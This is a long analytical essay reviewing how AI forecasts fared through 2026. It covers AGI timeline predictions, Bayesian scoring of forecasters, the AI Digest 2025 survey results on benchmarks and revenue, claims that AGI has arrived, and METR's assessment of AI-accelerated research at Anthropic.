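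People easily make too much of a quiet few years. In March 2023 "titotal" predicted no AGI for ten years and an AI bubble that would deflate as people noticed the limits of deep learning. In November 2025 another commenter wrote that the jury was still out on the bubble but that the prediction "still looks good". It did, but so did nearly everyone's. Samotsvety gave about 90% to no AGI by the end of 2026. Someone who gave 100% earns only

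$$\log_2 \frac{1.00}{0.90} \approx 0.15 \text{ bits}$$

of credit over them, less than a sixth of what Yudkowsky gained on Christiano from the Olympiad.

Forecasters' later estimates are also evidence about their earlier ones. People who expect to move a date closer next year should move it now, so a calibrated forecaster's revisions should go in both directions about equally. Metaculus's median date for general AI went from 2040 to about 2033 and then to 2030, which suggests that its users reacted too slowly. This is weaker evidence than the actual outcome would be, because the latest estimate could be the mistaken one.

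Shane Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, having named dates around then for more than a decade. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance* reports that he later gave the same odds for what he was by then calling "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which includes feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Minimal AGI is close to what he described in 2023, so he has not obviously lowered the bar, but anyone who thought he meant AI capable of Einstein's work by 2028 would need to add several years.

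In a second interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", although he would not have predicted the specific direction that coding took. A chief executive's assessment of his own predictions deserves some suspicion, but Todd's scoring of the 18 months to October 2026 roughly agrees with it. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and that almost everybody else had expected slower progress than occurred. Events that the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

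Forecasters can also make their predictions easier to check. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, chose an easier and a harder task in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task that year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She started scoring in August, after deciding that AI had clearly got a paper into a top mathematics journal, contrary to her forecast, but that result proved ambiguous when examined more closely.

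### Why "under 1%" has not failed

Sanders and Chau gave AGI by 2043 less than a 1% and a 5% chance respectively. Only AGI itself could prove them wrong outright, and if it hasn't come by 2043 they will score almost perfectly. In the meantime one can ask how much the events since 2023 should have changed their minds. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{AGI by 2043})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no AGI by 2043})}$$

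Suppose that the progress since 2023 was 20 times as likely in a world heading for AGI by 2043 as in one that was not. A forecaster who started with a 5% probability of AGI by 2043 should now be at 51%, while one who started at 1% should be at only 17%. So someone could treat this progress as strong evidence for AGI by 2043 and still consistently think that Sanders will turn out to be right. The factor of 20 is invented, and the hard part in practice is agreeing on what it should be.

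Sanders and his co-author, Ari Allyn-Feuer, got their number by multiplying ten steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones succeed:

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
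| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The 2026 proofs are relevant mainly to the first step. Even if the first three steps are treated as certain, the total rises only to about 10%. The criteria are also very strict. A superhuman AI that was too expensive to replace ordinary workers would not count, nor would a cheap one that was brilliant at some jobs and useless at others.

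The method's weakness is that a long chain of steps gets a very low probability even when the doubt about each step is modest. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and few people are comfortable assigning 99% to anything. Success at one step may also make the others more likely than the estimate accounted for, since an AI that could do research might design better robots and cheaper chips.

Chau's forecast has held up less well. He supported his estimate of under 5% by claiming that AI progress was slowing down, which had proved false by 2025. The forecast could still come true for some other reason. Hanson's forecast of "centuries" is harder to test than either, because nobody alive today is likely to see it confirmed, although AGI could disprove it at any time.

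### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some people think all of these dates are too late. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford published an essay saying AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still thinks so. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a program that learns to predict the next word must learn a good deal about the world, and can then take on an open-ended set of tasks. He considers generality separate from skill, so he regards the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate. He considers a pocket calculator narrow, despite its superhuman ability.

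This is a reasonable use of the word "general", and close to that of the researchers who popularised the term. It does not make the other forecasts wrong, since most of those forecasters also required a level of skill.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang soon announced that "AGI has arrived", two years ahead of his own deadline. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both also run companies that profit when people believe such claims. But in 2023 Huang had defined AGI only as achieving results close to a normal person's on a range of tests, and by that standard he has a good case.

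The strongest evidence for Astra's generality comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

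Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten very different tasks in his 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. That claim can be disputed for one task, turning any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, because within days OpenAI had used Astra to do this for its Navier–Stokes solution. But a more capable internal model had found the solution, so the solution is poor evidence that Astra, the system Brockman was talking about, is AGI.

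Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI long before it became a business, also told Musser that today's systems fall short. Bach thinks a truly intelligent machine would learn far more from far less data than the whole internet. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach's objection is about how a machine becomes capable, so it can't be answered by listing what a machine can do. Goertzel's standard is severe in a different way, because most people couldn't match his abilities either.

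OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is much stricter than anything Huang or Amodei described in 2023. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of using computers and 41.4% on a test of automating office processes. OpenAI has its own benchmark of professional work, GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra.

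## Which kinds of reasoning went with accuracy

Most AGI forecasts can't be scored yet, but enough others have come due to check whether some kinds of reasoning were more accurate than others. Forecasters had five common habits: extending a measured trend, ruling out a task as beyond language models by their nature, inferring social effects directly from what AI could do, expecting slow adoption because earlier technologies spread slowly, and giving one confident date where a range would have been wiser.

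Anyone who knows the results can find patterns like these. Suppose none of the five habits affects accuracy, but in a small sample each has a one-in-five chance of looking clearly good or bad by luck. The chance that at least one stands out is then $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The famous cases are also hand-picked, and many depend on a single development, the rapid improvement of language models after 2022. The patterns are therefore hypotheses. Testing them properly requires forecasters who wrote down their reasons before the outcome. A survey of forecasts for 2025 comes fairly close.

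### Extending a measured trend

Trend extrapolation has the best record of the five kinds of reasoning. OpenAI's engineers used it to predict GPT-4's loss, and neither the participants in the 2022 tournament nor their median forecast beat trend extrapolation.

It also held up against a good argument that progress would slow. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think. Companies can't keep multiplying thinking time without many more chips, so analysts came to expect slower progress, but progress sped up. METR's time horizon at 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had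 expected about 170 days (5.6 months).

The hard part is choosing which stretch of the trend to extend. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 4.8 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, a year later it will be

$$4.8 \times 2^{12/d} \text{ hours.}$$

A doubling time of seven months gives about 16 hours by the end of the year, and one of 3.5 months gives about 52. In January, Ajeya Cotra started from the longer trend, which she thought implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year, given in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, is over 100 hours, well above even the faster trend.

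The 12-hour figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The trend becomes hardest to measure when the best models can do most of the longest tasks. People also disagree about the trend's shape. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) notes that the predicted dates differ vastly depending on whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially.

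### Ruling a task out because of what the model is

Predictions based on a model's design were least accurate when they treated a weakness as permanent. LeCun thought no model trained on text would learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and a forum sceptic thought a statistical parrot couldn't do mathematics. Both knew roughly how the models worked, but they didn't foresee how much developers could add, such as training by reward, to models that still wrote one token at a time.

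Marcus reasoned the same way about GPT-4. He expected it to have the same faults as GPT-3.5 because it was the same kind of system, released a few months later, and he was right. He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as correct. Claiming that a weakness will last another year is much safer than claiming that it will last forever, and the shorter claim can be scored.

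Williams (2026), a philosopher who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, makes a similar distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He thinks responsible sceptics should stop saying that AI can't do things it "is clearly on track" to do, and should dispute the speed and scale of change instead. The advice is sensible but easier to follow in hindsight. In November 2022 it was not clear to most people, including most AI researchers, that language models were on track to write Olympiad proofs.

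### One confident date

In late 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. This was a clear test, and he did not meet it. In 2025 David Patterson said there was "zero chance" that AGI, meaning AI capable of doing all jobs, would fail to arrive by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, he is about to be wrong, and his log score would be infinitely bad because he gave that outcome zero probability.

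A prediction that gives a single date can be accurate. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work by themselves for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026. At 50% reliability, Opus 4.6 seems to have confirmed this in February by reaching 12 hours, but at 80% reliability AI had reached only three hours by April. Schrittwieser's prediction, as Taylor quotes it, doesn't specify a reliability, so whether it was accurate depends on which level is used.

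Readers can also mistake the year in a scenario's title for a median forecast. In April 2025 a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over the work of building better AI during 2027. Taylor's collection gives the group's rough median for a superhuman programmer as 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone moved later, to late 2029, and then earlier, to mid-2028. Calibrated forecasters should revise in both directions like this, but the title *AI 2027* doesn't reflect those revisions.

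### A survey with the reasons attached

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people where AI would stand a year later. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) counts 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They were far from typical, since AI Digest found most of them through X and its own newsletter, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. But they all saw the same questions, and nearly all of the answers could be checked a year later.

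Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 matches a strong human solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
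| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, though slightly less good than they look. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, with a reported score of about 24% on FrontierMath. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast of 40% was nearly perfect partly because these two errors cancelled out.

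A few dozen people explained their answers, and Epoch AI found two likely causes of the error on Cybench. Some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would invite scrutiny. The second group may have been right about the companies' incentives but given them too much weight.

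On SWE-bench, respondents' explanations were better than their forecast. They pointed out that programming suits reasoning models, that companies work to raise this score, and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Sound reasons to expect a rise, like these, are often consistent with several different final scores. Epoch AI's reviewer agreed with all three points and was puzzled that the score stopped near 81%.

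AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, so the medians had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time would have scored. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. Three related questions are a small sample, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's judgement.

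### How the revenue forecasts went wrong

The largest financial error arose because many respondents extended a trend from an outdated starting figure, and growth then sped up. They reasoned that revenue would grow two to three times in a year and multiplied the survey's figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

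Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 57.7% did. Respondents were much too confident about revenue, where they had the least data to extrapolate from.

Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. Reviewing her own answers in Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and had "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue rather than December's multiplied by twelve. Then she realised that she had applied her growth rate to the survey's starting figure. Applying it to $6.4 billion instead would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low but respectable.

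She noticed that her errors were the opposite of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark results and overestimate AI's practical use. She forecast $110 billion for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that the figure would be under $300 billion.

### Why some records show too much optimism and others too little

Most of the forecasts about 2025 in Taylor's collection overestimated AI, while panels that answered set questions mostly underestimated it. The difference could be due to who made the forecasts, what they were about, or how soon they came due.

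| Forecasters | Subject | Time ahead | Usual error on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Taylor's collection | Claims of their own choosing, often about AGI or jobs | Up to two years | Expected too much |
| The *AI 2027* group | Measured quantities in their own scenario | Under a year | Expected too much |
| AI Digest's respondents | Set benchmarks | About a year | Small on most |
| Todd and most of his panel | Set benchmarks | About 16 months | Expected too little |
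| Participants in the 2022 tournament | Set benchmarks | Two to three years | Expected too little |

The last four groups all forecast measurable quantities, but they erred in different directions. The *AI 2027* group expected AI to transform the world within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities it forecast had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75%. The forecasts of AI Digest's enthusiastic readers were close. Those of the tournament's superforecasters, who doubted that AI would change much soon, were far too low. This suggests that the choice of forecasters explains much of the conflict, though the groups also answered in different years.

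Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also gave 60%, but for AI solving one or substantially helping to solve one by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about eight months after McLau's deadline and 14 years before the panel's. Spread evenly over 15 years, the panel's 60% would be 4% a year. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

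Accuracy also depends on what people forecast. Benchmark scores can rise gradually, but many of the claims people repeat require AI to take over something completely. In 2025 a popular account on X said that the Chinese agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, a claim that no amount of steady benchmark progress would have made true.

The forecasts' deadlines explain the least about their accuracy. A long-range forecast can be scored already only if the event came earlier than predicted, which makes the panels look more pessimistic than they were. But Hypermind's forecasters had a fixed 2022 deadline for the MATH benchmark and still guessed far too low, as did Todd's panel on questions due the following year.

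Forecasters who expected fast progress did not always overestimate it by much. The AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave bolder benchmark forecasts than the others but scored about the same. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, lists three of its staff at 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did well on Cybench and public concern, and worst on benchmarks where they overestimated progress. The list includes only staff who agreed to be named, so it may make the staff as a whole look more accurate than they were.

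### Revenue, jobs and public opinion

Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, reviewed his essays shortly before the first reasoning models appeared. He judged that he had been mostly right about what AI could do but wrong about how fast people would adapt to it. He had expected the creative industries to reorganise and routine office work to change sooner than they did. He concluded that only people in his own bubble had adopted AI quickly, and he resolved to pay more attention to base rates.

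The AI Digest respondents who expected public concern to rise sharply made a similar inference. Some thought that better AI would quickly disrupt the job market and make safety a leading political issue, and they gave figures above 5%, but the result was about 0.6%.

The revenue result is the counterexample, because people who were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone still expected too small an effect. Revenue kept accelerating afterwards, with Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* giving growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. He attributes this mainly to the mix of companies. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. That pattern may not last, and in October AI Forecast Ledger listed a news report that OpenAI's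 revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

Revenue also doesn't measure every kind of benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the value American consumers get from generative AI, beyond what they pay, rose 54% in a year, from $112 billion to $172 billion. The companies' sales grew much faster.

The forecasters who expected slow adoption relied on history. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect large economic and social effects to take decades. Employment totals support them so far, and Krugman was right about 2023 for the same reason. The growth in revenue and ChatGPT's first million users in five days count against any simple version of the argument. Factories had to rebuild around electric motors, but most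 office workers already had the computer they needed to use a chatbot.

A possible explanation is that effects arrive quickly when one person can decide to buy something and slowly when many people have to change how they work together. IBM's experience fits this explanation, since its AskHR program took over most routine staff enquiries but replaced few jobs. But it also came after the results, and nobody seems to have recorded it as a forecast in 2023.

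### Whether organisations will set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery takes two years and trials take eight, making discovery ten times faster would shorten the whole process from ten years to 8.2.

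They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do research of their own, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

In a separate note, Narayanan offers programming as a precedent. In 2025 many people hoped or feared that software engineers would become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. He writes that many teams have since reached that point but still need engineers, and that new software comes out only moderately faster. AI Forecast Ledger cites an Ars Technica report of a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

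People who expect AI to speed up AI research reply that it already has at one company. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

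Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this implies a far larger effect on the researchers themselves. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is unchanged, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up:

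$$2^2 \text{ to } 3^2 = 4 \text{ to } 9 \text{ times}$$

She raises this to perhaps 10, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

This surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in their most aggressive model. They all now think that AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

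Their new forecast relies heavily on one report, most of which outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where Kapoor and colleagues already accept that AI has improved quickly.

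The report weakens one argument for slow progress. Some economists had expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel out most of the benefit of extra labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling rules out the strong form of that view, but he still finds it plausible that computing power will become the limit somewhat later.

But faster research inside an AI company does not by itself shorten a drug trial. Anthropic can reorganise its own work without waiting for a regulator and can test a new model in much less time than doctors need to follow patients. A much more capable AI might help people redesign the trials, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to study what prevents computer simulation from replacing some of the testing.
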